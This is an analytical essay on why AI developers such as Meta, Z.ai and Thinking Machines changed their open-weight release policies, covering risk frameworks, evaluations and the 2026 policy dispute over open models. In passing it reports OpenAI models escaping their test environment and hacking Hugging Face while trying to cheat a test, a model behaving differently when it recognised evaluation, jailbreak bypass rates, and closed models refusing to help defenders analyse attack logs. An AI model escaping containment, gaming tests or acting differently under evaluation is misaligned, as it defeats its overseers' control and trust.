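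The policy had an exception. In April 2024 Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible. Like OpenAI's founders, he did not say what ability or test result would meet that condition.

### Falling behind in 2025

Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not become the most advanced model in the industry. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the Llama family's reception among users and in independent rankings as "middling". In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. VentureBeat reported that Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

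At the end of July 2025, Zuckerberg published a note on superintelligence, AI that surpasses people. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but said superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported.

The note did not contradict the exception he had made in 2024. But he supported his caution with a forecast and a general observation, and cited no test showing that a particular model was too dangerous to publish. His interests had also changed, since Meta was now spending far more on AI and had more to lose by giving the results away.

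*Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* suggests that Zuckerberg wrote his 2024 essay arguing for open source before Meta felt it was falling behind. This is doubtful, because the same article says that executives were obsessed with beating GPT-4 while developing Llama 3, which Meta released three months before the essay. Meta therefore felt behind both when it was publishing its best models and when it began to hold back. The heavy spending and Llama 4's poor reception were new in 2025.

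### The closed Muse Spark

Wang's team built Muse Spark in nine months, and Meta launched it on 8 April 2026 in its Meta AI app. The company said the model significantly narrowed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta did not publish the weights but said it planned to release a version under an open-source licence. The October release was therefore partly the result of an earlier plan. But like OpenAI with GPT-2, Meta had not said in advance what conditions a model would have to meet before it released the weights.

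Meta had a commercial reason to keep Muse Spark closed. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* noted that investors wanted proof that technology companies' spending on AI would pay off. Meta was letting selected partners try Muse Spark through an API, and *Life After Llama* interpreted this as a bid for the business customers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also called the change a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

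Meta also had a safety reason. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated nearly three weeks after the launch, rated the model as likely "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Wang later said that Meta does not usually open its most advanced technology because of both security and performance, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

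### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

By July Meta was moving back toward openness. It signed that month's open letter supporting open-weight models, and Zuckerberg argued in the Wall Street Journal that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model it offered.

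The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone because people's values conflict, so safety had to come from a balance of power in which many people had capable AI systems that kept each other in check. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person would win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argued that one person with a superhuman hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems.

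The comparison with lawyers works best where attack and defence are about equally easy. In court, the two sides take turns and a judge enforces the rules. An attacker needs only one flaw to get into a hospital's network, and the hospital may take months to install a fix even if its own AI finds the flaw first. Bengio's example of a contagious pathogen raises the same problem.

Zuckerberg partly recognised this. He wrote that defenders must always have more power and resources than attackers, and proposed that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models so it could start protecting important systems early. He also expected defenders to have more computing power and, in some cases, more advanced models. But in that case, much of the protection comes from these advantages rather than from giving everyone the same model.

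He was less certain about biology. He wrote that there were few precedents to show how likely an attack was, and that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades without this becoming a major problem. He wanted laboratories to keep reducing the risk and governments to control dangerous materials. If harmful examples began to appear, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy". Adjusting later does nothing about models that are already public, and Scott Alexander's argument for waiting until the first small disaster has the same limitation.

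Zuckerberg acknowledged that publishing capable models carries risks, but thought the most dangerous course was for leading laboratories to build powerful models and keep them for themselves. His argument supports wide access more strongly than it supports open weights, since a company can sell or give away access to a closed model. His later decision to withhold Muse Wonder's weights therefore does not quite contradict it, although users of a closed model still depend on its developer.

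Critics attacked Zuckerberg's argument and his motives. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out that AI models had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and one of the models was Meta's. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that open models were important but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used its models. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote both men in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

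Reporters and analysts also saw commercial reasons for the return to openness. Nolan suggested that Meta wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline of Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) calls Meta's AI strategy "struggling". Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* pointed to demand driven by the surging cost of running AI and businesses' desire for more control over their models.

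Zuckerberg himself gave an organisational explanation, writing that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that its new laboratory was up and running. This may explain a pause in releases, but not why Meta launched Muse Spark in April without releasing its weights.

### What became of the 2024 argument

Zuckerberg's clearest failed prediction was that Llama would become the standard and lead the industry. Chinese developers' open-weight models overtook it. In Dunivin's study of scientific papers from the first half of 2026, Qwen was more than twice as popular as Llama. In the 2026 essay, which did not mention Llama, Zuckerberg conceded that foreign laboratories had several advantages in open models and asked the US government to loosen its restrictions on training data.

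Zuckerberg's claim that Meta did not need to sell access to models has also become less true. In July 2026 the company opened an API for outside developers, and in August he described an auction in which customers would pay for extra computing. Advertising still funds most of Meta's work, so giving away a model costs Meta less than it would cost OpenAI. But a cloud company that hosts Meta's published weights now competes with Meta's own API, a change Zuckerberg did not discuss either.

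In 2024 he argued that publishing a model gave away little because competitors copy each other quickly. In 2026 he still wrote that innovations spread within months, but he concluded that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was arguing against government rules that would delay American companies, but the same reasoning applies to publishing weights, because a company that publishes its best model on launch day gives up those two months.

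Meta's behaviour fits the newer view. In the Llama years, it usually released the weights of its best finished model when it announced the model. Muse Spark 1.2, however, was already on the market on 10 August, and Meta released its weights 66 days later, after launching a stronger version.

Zuckerberg dropped two other premises without comment. One was the fear of depending on a competitor's platform, which Meta could also have avoided by building a good closed model of its own. The other was that secrecy is useless because spies will steal the weights anyway. Meta now requires stronger protection against theft for its riskier models, which makes sense only if theft is preventable to some extent.

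The premises about safety and customers' needs have not changed. Zuckerberg still argues that many people can find more flaws than a few can, and that defenders with more computing power can stop attackers who have the same model. As a new example, he said companies had recently relied on open models to repair security flaws. Constellation's account of what businesses want also supports his 2024 claim that they value control.

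Zuckerberg's attitude to caution changed most between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 he said Meta had to be careful about what it opened. In 2026 he wrote that society should be "extremely careful" about restricting what people can do with AI, because restrictions lead to centralised power. He did not explain what had happened to the safety concerns in his earlier note, but he did announce that Meta's board of directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. In April that authority had belonged mainly to Wang, who was also responsible for making Meta's models competitive. The board is more detached than Wang, but Zuckerberg controls the company.

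### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

On 2 September Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3. Wang called it competitive with Claude Fable 5.1, better than GPT-5.6 Sol at programming and ahead of every Chinese model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of version 1.3 but still intended to publish those of version 1.2.

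Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that others must pay or make an agreement. Muse Glimmer's licence has no such limits. Meta therefore puts fewer limits on its small model than on its earlier flagship, and it does not release the weights of its newest models.

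Meta says the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, so it needs expensive hardware but not a data centre. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 of those 1,024 gigabytes. At two bytes, a common format, they would need 1,632 gigabytes, so a desktop copy has to be compressed. A small company or a moderately rich criminal could afford to run the model, although retraining it would cost much more.

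Kitson suggests that the release fits the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some paperwork. This was probably at most a minor reason for the release. Kitson and Constantin both point out that the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones, and Meta's commercial limits may disqualify Muse Spark Open anyway.

Competition with China is a more plausible reason. Wang expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the United States to remain the centre of their development. He told reporters he expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomed this. Meta could call Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which was easier to achieve than beating the best closed models.

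### What changed between April and October

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, sorts models into three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, and critical. A model is high risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of a list of scenarios leading to catastrophe, such as a small group with little skill carrying out complex work on a biological weapon. Meta may deploy such a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

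The new policy is more specific than the one it replaced. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had called the earlier version's commitments very general and its proposed safeguards unpromising. The new policy is also stricter in one respect than the marginal-risk rules of some other developers. Meta counts a catastrophic outcome if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI, so a competitor's release does not automatically lower the risk rating of Meta's next model.

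In its first report on Muse Spark, Meta compared the model with three unnamed open-source models on tests of the hardest steps in making chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on chemical threats, compared with 53.3% for the best open model, and 50.0% on biological threats, compared with 56.3%. Both scored 92.0% on practical execution. On the last two tests, publishing Muse Spark would have added nothing to what people could already download, but Meta still rated it high risk.

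Meta then reduced the risk by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and building systems to detect people who kept trying and monitor for threatening patterns over time. The deployed service refused 98.0% of the requests in BioTIER, a test on biological weapons. The framework's example of an acceptable result is a refusal rate of at least 80% on this test, and 40% when testers try to trick their way around the safeguards.

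A 40% refusal rate would offer little protection by itself. If attempts were independent, someone would have a 94% chance of getting at least one answer in three tries. Meta can detect repeated attempts on its own service and block the user, but it can't do this when someone runs a downloaded model.

The next version was more capable. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives these percentage scores on tests of potentially dangerous skills.

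| Test | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 49.7 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Using software for biological design | 39.2 | 55.2 | 67.4 |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| CyberGym (flaws in real software) | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 |

Meta could no longer rule out that the model was high risk in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology. This rating was cautious, because version 1.1 succeeded only 0.8% of the time on ExploitGym, a harder hacking test, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5. The table also shows that by July Meta had nearly caught up in some subjects but was well behind in others. Meta was bolder in public, saying that version 1.1 surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Weiss 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*).

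The tests may understate what the models can do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being evaluated more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta checked 20 evaluations and found that this recognition affected the model's behaviour in three, none of which concerned dangerous abilities.

In October Meta released the weights of version 1.2, a successor to both of these models. It said it had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights raise special considerations. It reported "strong safeguards" in the areas it measured and said the model met the thresholds for release.

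Those thresholds should be harder to meet for an open-weight model. The April framework says that before releasing one, Meta will train it on dangerous subjects to find the upper limit of its abilities, and will test its safeguards against people who can retrain it. If Meta followed these rules, it could have approved the release after finding either that version 1.2 stayed below high risk even after hostile training or that the safeguards survived such training.

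Either result would be surprising. Meta had been unable to get version 1.1 below the high threshold even without hostile training, and safety training added to a finished model is usually fragile, as the tests of gpt-oss and circuit breaking showed. Meta did not say in its announcement which result it obtained, and gave no scores for a retrained copy. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) advertises software for fine-tuning the model and training it with reinforcement learning.

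The standard may also have changed. In the announcement, Meta cited a policy with a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and did not say whether its thresholds match those of April. Meta referred readers to the model's documentation for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon. A late report matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot recall the weights if outside experts find a mistake.

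In the announcement, Meta did not defend the release by arguing that other strong open-weight models were already available and that withholding its own would protect few people. That argument may be correct and could justify the release, but under Meta's April framework, it would not have been a reason to lower a model's rating.

Meta's safety findings therefore explain why it kept Muse Spark closed in April better than they explain why it opened version 1.2 in October. The commercial explanation fits both decisions. In April, Muse Spark was Meta's newest model and its first chance to win business customers after Llama 4. By October, version 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model, and publishing it won goodwill from developers at a smaller commercial loss. However, the newest model is usually also the most dangerous, so a cautious company and a profit-seeking one would often hold back the same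 models. Meta published no performance figures for Muse Wonder, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether it is keeping that model closed mainly for security or for competitive reasons.

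## The dispute of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The same day, Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. Over the next two weeks American officials considered banning Chinese open-weight models, technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests. Because they were all reacting to the same news, it is easier to tell who changed their position and who found a new argument for the position they already held.

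### How close Kimi K3 came

Moonshot said K3 rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the release rattled investors (Fortune, 2026). Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI as "Head of Strategic Futures", gave a more precise estimate the next day in a post that Dellinger quotes. He wrote that K3 seemed about as good at programming as the best public models of early 2026, and that distillation could not explain its performance. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, so Ball had little reason to flatter the model.

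K3 was further behind at hacking, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which the British and American testing institutes published on 23 July 2026. The institutes asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven.

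Even one success in ten matters, because attackers can try again. But a real network would be harder to break into, since the simulated one had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

The institutes switched off the safeguards on the closed models to measure the models' full ability. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The public versions of the closed models have safeguards that would block some requests, so the gap between K3 and the closed models was smaller for a criminal than these scores suggest.

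### One break-in, two lessons

During an internal test, OpenAI models escaped from their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's staff had not told them to do this and did not know about it for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

Critics of open weights saw the attack as an example of what anyone might soon be able to do. Perrigo reported a common estimate that open models were three to six months behind the closed models responsible for it. OpenAI could shut down its own models, but nobody can shut down every copy of a model whose weights have been published. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell University, added in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) that it helps to have a company to hold liable, as Hugging Face had.

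Supporters of open weights pointed to Hugging Face's account of its defence. To analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, the company first sent the logs to closed models through their APIs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. It complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while safeguards had obstructed its own investigation (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

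Some reporters exaggerated the Chinese model's role. Perrigo wrote that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using an open Chinese model. But SC Media reported that Hugging Face's own monitoring system, which also used a language model, detected the attack, and that the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, helped investigate it afterwards.

GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it answered requests that closed models refused. A closed model could answer them too if its developer loosened the safeguards for security teams it had already checked, although a company under attack may not have time to apply. Open weights did allow Hugging Face to keep the attacker's data and its own credentials on its premises. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

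Critics feared that GLM-5.2 would help attackers too. Eight days before Hugging Face's disclosure, CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of the model and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Investigators and attackers may send a model the same commands, so weaker safeguards help both.

The break-in showed that a defender sometimes needs an open model, but one case is not enough to tell whether defenders gain more than attackers. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that an attacker had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

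### Talk of a ban

K3 revived an effort within the Trump administration to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, so that Americans would have needed a licence to access them. It had also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. Security agencies had considered publishing a warning, and the White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

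Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all these plans, but some of those officials had since left. According to Just Security, the options under discussion in 2026 also included a national emergency declaration and a ban on Chinese models in government systems.

Ball wrote that the government could get every regulated business to stop using Chinese models without a formal ban, just by warning that the models might contain back doors. One of Axios' sources said something similar was already happening through purchasing rules, threats and public pressure on companies that used the models.

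The weights would remain on the internet under either a ban or pressure, so both measures would mostly affect law-abiding companies. They might protect those companies from a hidden flaw in a Chinese model, and they would certainly protect American developers from cheaper competition, but they would do little to stop a hacker.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that every three to five months, these laboratories or their allies had proposed banning open-source models. The source was anonymous and did not name a laboratory, so the claim is hard to assess. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters that he had not been part of any conversation with officials about banning Chinese open models, but he was speaking only for himself.

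Sacks also used the Hugging Face incident to argue that American developers should loosen their models' safeguards. He saw no reason to limit the models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He had already warned in June that restricting access to advanced American models would undercut the strategy President Trump had announced a year earlier, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

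By 24 July the administration had separated its complaint about China from the question of open weights. It accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies for such conduct. But Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, also defended open development and said legitimate distillation was vital to it, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

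This was mostly an old policy applied to a new model. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an April memo in which Kratsios made the same kind of accusation. The accusation would have been just as serious if Moonshot had kept K3's weights private.

### The industry letter

The same day, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading sellers of closed models, had not signed. OpenAI soon did. Google, which was still absent when TechRadar reported this, signed during the weekend, but Anthropic never did. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

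*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter published by Microsoft, argued that open weights reduce costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of weights once they are published, and altered versions are hard to trace. They opposed a ban because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and because closed models can also fail or be breached. They also defended distillation as a normal technique. They did not mention China, although Chinese models had caused the dispute.

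The signatories preferred "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" to an assumption that closed models are safer, but they did not say whether "demonstrated" includes dangers found in testing or only harms that have already happened. The first reading is compatible with checking models before release. Under the second, protections would come too late to recall the model that caused the harm.

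Most of them were restating a position that suited them. Hugging Face and EleutherAI had always supported open models, and Meta was about to start publishing its own again. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), a company's source of income helps predict its view. Nvidia, for example, benefits from any model that creates demand for its chips. Artzi added that Nvidia would prefer many small customers to a few large ones that could afford to design their own chips. He said academics like him have an interest too, since they depend on open models for research, and disclosed that he also worked for Google DeepMind.

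OpenAI's signature was more surprising because it sold closed models, and because Ball had called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" a week earlier. But signing did not oblige OpenAI to publish anything. The signatories recommended "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised models for everything else. OpenAI could accept this division, since it had published gpt-oss in 2025 while keeping its best models closed. Signing was also an easy way to answer Sacks's accusation. Google also already published some models and kept others closed, so neither company had to change its release policy.

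Ball's position is harder to classify. He worked in the White House in 2025 and helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open-weight models. Even in his July post, he wrote that he "might be fine" with publishing models that added as little risk as K3. He objected mainly on economic grounds, arguing that open models discourage investment in AI and would eventually lead the state to provide AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism". Joining OpenAI had given him an interest in this argument, but the Action Plan is weak evidence of what he personally believed before.

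The economic argument does not depend on Ball's motives. Artzi also asked who would pay for training. Volunteers can donate their time to write open-source software, but someone has to buy the chips and electricity for a large model. Artzi noted that if Chinese developers rely on distillation, they are benefiting in part from money that closed developers have spent. The funding problem is a reason to doubt that open-weight models can keep up indefinitely without subsidies, but it is not evidence that publishing their weights is dangerous.

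### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and had held the same views for years. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter that open weights give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses.

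Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. This danger did not depend on whether the government published the model's weights, and a model trained in secret might be the most dangerous. His second fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would behave dangerously. He thought open weights could increase this risk, but that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate businesses were unlikely to be the attackers.

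He also proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and the equipment to make them out of China, and act against industrial-scale distillation. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

The statement supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic had not changed its mind. He cited an essay from six months earlier that set out the same two fears, and Anthropic had acted consistently with them by keeping the weights of its Claude models private. His interests were mixed. By rejecting a ban on Chinese models, he gave up a possible advantage, since a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. But limits on chips and distillation would hurt many of the same competitors, and Anthropic already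 tested its own models.

Amodei disputed what he took to be the letter's claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. The signatories had written only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that open models strengthen defence, without saying whether they help defenders more than attackers. But Amodei, like Bengio, pointed to biology, where someone might use a capable model to make a pandemic virus years before a vaccine was ready.

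One objection to his proposal is that mandatory testing would effectively ban capable open models. A closed developer can get a dangerous model through testing by adding safeguards and monitoring its customers, but an open developer cannot monitor its users, and a fair test would have to assume that they will try to remove the safeguards. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an MIT Technology Review article, a recent study found that no existing method withstands every kind of tampering. An open-weight model capable enough to be dangerous would therefore almost certainly fail.

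The exemption for weaker models would help only temporarily. If open models are six months behind closed ones, they will reach any fixed threshold about six months after closed models do. From then on, every leading open-weight model might need protection that nobody knows how to provide.

Amodei replied that whether open models add risk, and whether developers can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He mentioned research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio as a promising way to make open weights safer. Relying on tests answers the charge that he wanted to prohibit a whole category of models, because models like gpt-oss could presumably pass, but the objection still applies to the strongest models. Amodei did not specify where the government should set the threshold or whether it should count only the risk a model adds to what is already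 available, and whether the tests worked as a ban would depend on both.

He conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective. If only American developers had to pass the tests, they might withhold models while Chinese developers published equally dangerous ones. He thought China might cooperate to guard against biological weapons because it would also be at risk.

The next day, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published another letter, which Willison describes. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. Amodei, Jack Clark and Ilya Sutskever signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose company had just endorsed open weights. Someone could consistently support both letters, because the second was not about publishing weights. It also shows that a company's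 signature is weak evidence of what its senior staff fear.

### Thinking Machines' stages

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, had recently published the weights of two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. On 31 July it explained its policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company had joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July to promote open models for defence, but it is not listed among the companies that signed the letter.

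Under its policy, release depends on both the model and how ready the rest of the world is for it. The policy considers what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens when someone removes its safeguards. It also considers the world's readiness, such as whether organisations have repaired their software and can detect attacks. A model that is unsafe to publish one year may therefore be acceptable the next.

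Thinking Machines proposed three options between secrecy and publication: a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's own machines, and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". This resembles OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, except that OpenAI published smaller versions first. Thinking Machines could instead give people controlled access to the full model, so defenders could learn from the same model that attackers would eventually obtain.

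Thinking Machines ran its own tests on Inkling, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to find its most dangerous abilities. FAR.AI tested whether it would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested it for behaviour such as sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models. It acknowledged that being less capable than those models was not enough to rule out added risk, because a weaker model can still be more dangerous if it is easier to use or customise, so it considered those features too.

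The approach has the same weakness as OpenAI's staged release in 2019. Thinking Machines did not say what test result would keep a model at one stage, or how it would measure whether society was ready. Inkling was also an easy case because more capable open-weight models already existed. The company sells a service for fine-tuning open models, so publishing its own fits its business. As a new actor with no earlier policy against release, it was setting out a position rather than reversing one.

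### GLM-5.3

Z.ai changed its practice more visibly than any company that signed a letter. It had published GLM-5.2 in June, but on 14 August it announced the delay to GLM-5.3's weights and gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. According to Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai's access scheme resembled Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had given trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview that spring.

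In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws. It scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, but lower than both on ExploitBench, which tests how well models develop exploits. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But the screening and monitoring do not cover downloaded copies.

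Anthropic published its own analysis after the weights became public. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

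Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals entirely, so the bypass rates matter less than the comparison with Claude. If closed models with similar skills do resist misuse, GLM-5.3's marginal risk is greater than one would estimate from its test scores alone. But Fasano and colleagues tested only simple attacks, and Anthropic stood to gain from the finding that its product was safer. CAISI had independently concluded on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which supports the team's account of its abilities but not the comparison of safeguards.

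They also cited the model to defend Anthropic's caution in the spring. By their account, trusted defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before criminals could obtain a similar model. This head start lasted about four months, from April until Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It helped only if the defenders also repaired the flaws, which takes longer than finding them.

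Responses to the report mostly repeated the arguments of July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still wanted the United States to develop more open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute said the clearest reason to support them was to prevent a concentration of power. She had contributed to the 2023 study that warned against open-sourcing highly capable models, so her remark shows that someone can take both dangers seriously. Others compared open models to Linux, whose many users find and repair its flaws. Newsroom America also reports that many experts favoured staged release, in which models become more accessible as developers gain confidence in their safety.

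Anthropic's report added evidence for an existing position. In July Amodei had asked for tests to decide whether weights should be released. His company supplied one in September, but the weights were already public. Z.ai had measured its model's hacking skills before deciding how to release it.

### Federal policy since 2024

The US government has considered restricting open weights several times without doing so. In July 2024, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, partly because they could spread American technology abroad, and left each developer to decide what to publish.

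In August 2026 the White House kept to this position in a framework for testing new AI models. Companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, whereas Amodei had asked a week earlier for compulsory tests of both open and closed models. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, but according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

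Chinese models remained a separate problem because a voluntary arrangement gives Moonshot or Alibaba no reason to take part. Officials could still use the Entity List and sanctions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House, warned that the exemption could help Chinese companies. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argued for a middle course that would begin by gathering better evidence about the models.

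The government was already gathering some evidence. CAISI helped publish the test of K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and it assessed both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. This is close to the monitoring that officials recommended in 2024, but the government has not said what result would lead it to act. It also has more control over American closed models, as its June order to Anthropic showed, than over Chinese open ones such as K3, which no American order could have stopped Moonshot from publishing.

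## Do reversals follow evidence of risk or competitive position?

The US government tested open-weight models in 2026 without saying what result would make it act. Most developers who changed their release policies had not set such a condition either, so the timing of their decisions is often the best clue to their reasons. They may have learned how dangerous a release would be, or publishing weights may have become better or worse for their business. Comparing these explanations requires knowing what evidence of risk existed at each date, and until recently there was little.

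### Early studies and the missing baseline

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for analysing a kind of misuse: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show what risk open models add, consider how people could defend against the added risk, and state the uncertainty. They assessed seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. One, for example, had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet.

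Kapoor and colleagues thought open image models had already added considerable risk, because people could fine-tune them to make sexual images of a particular person. They judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, but much stronger models have since made that judgment outdated.

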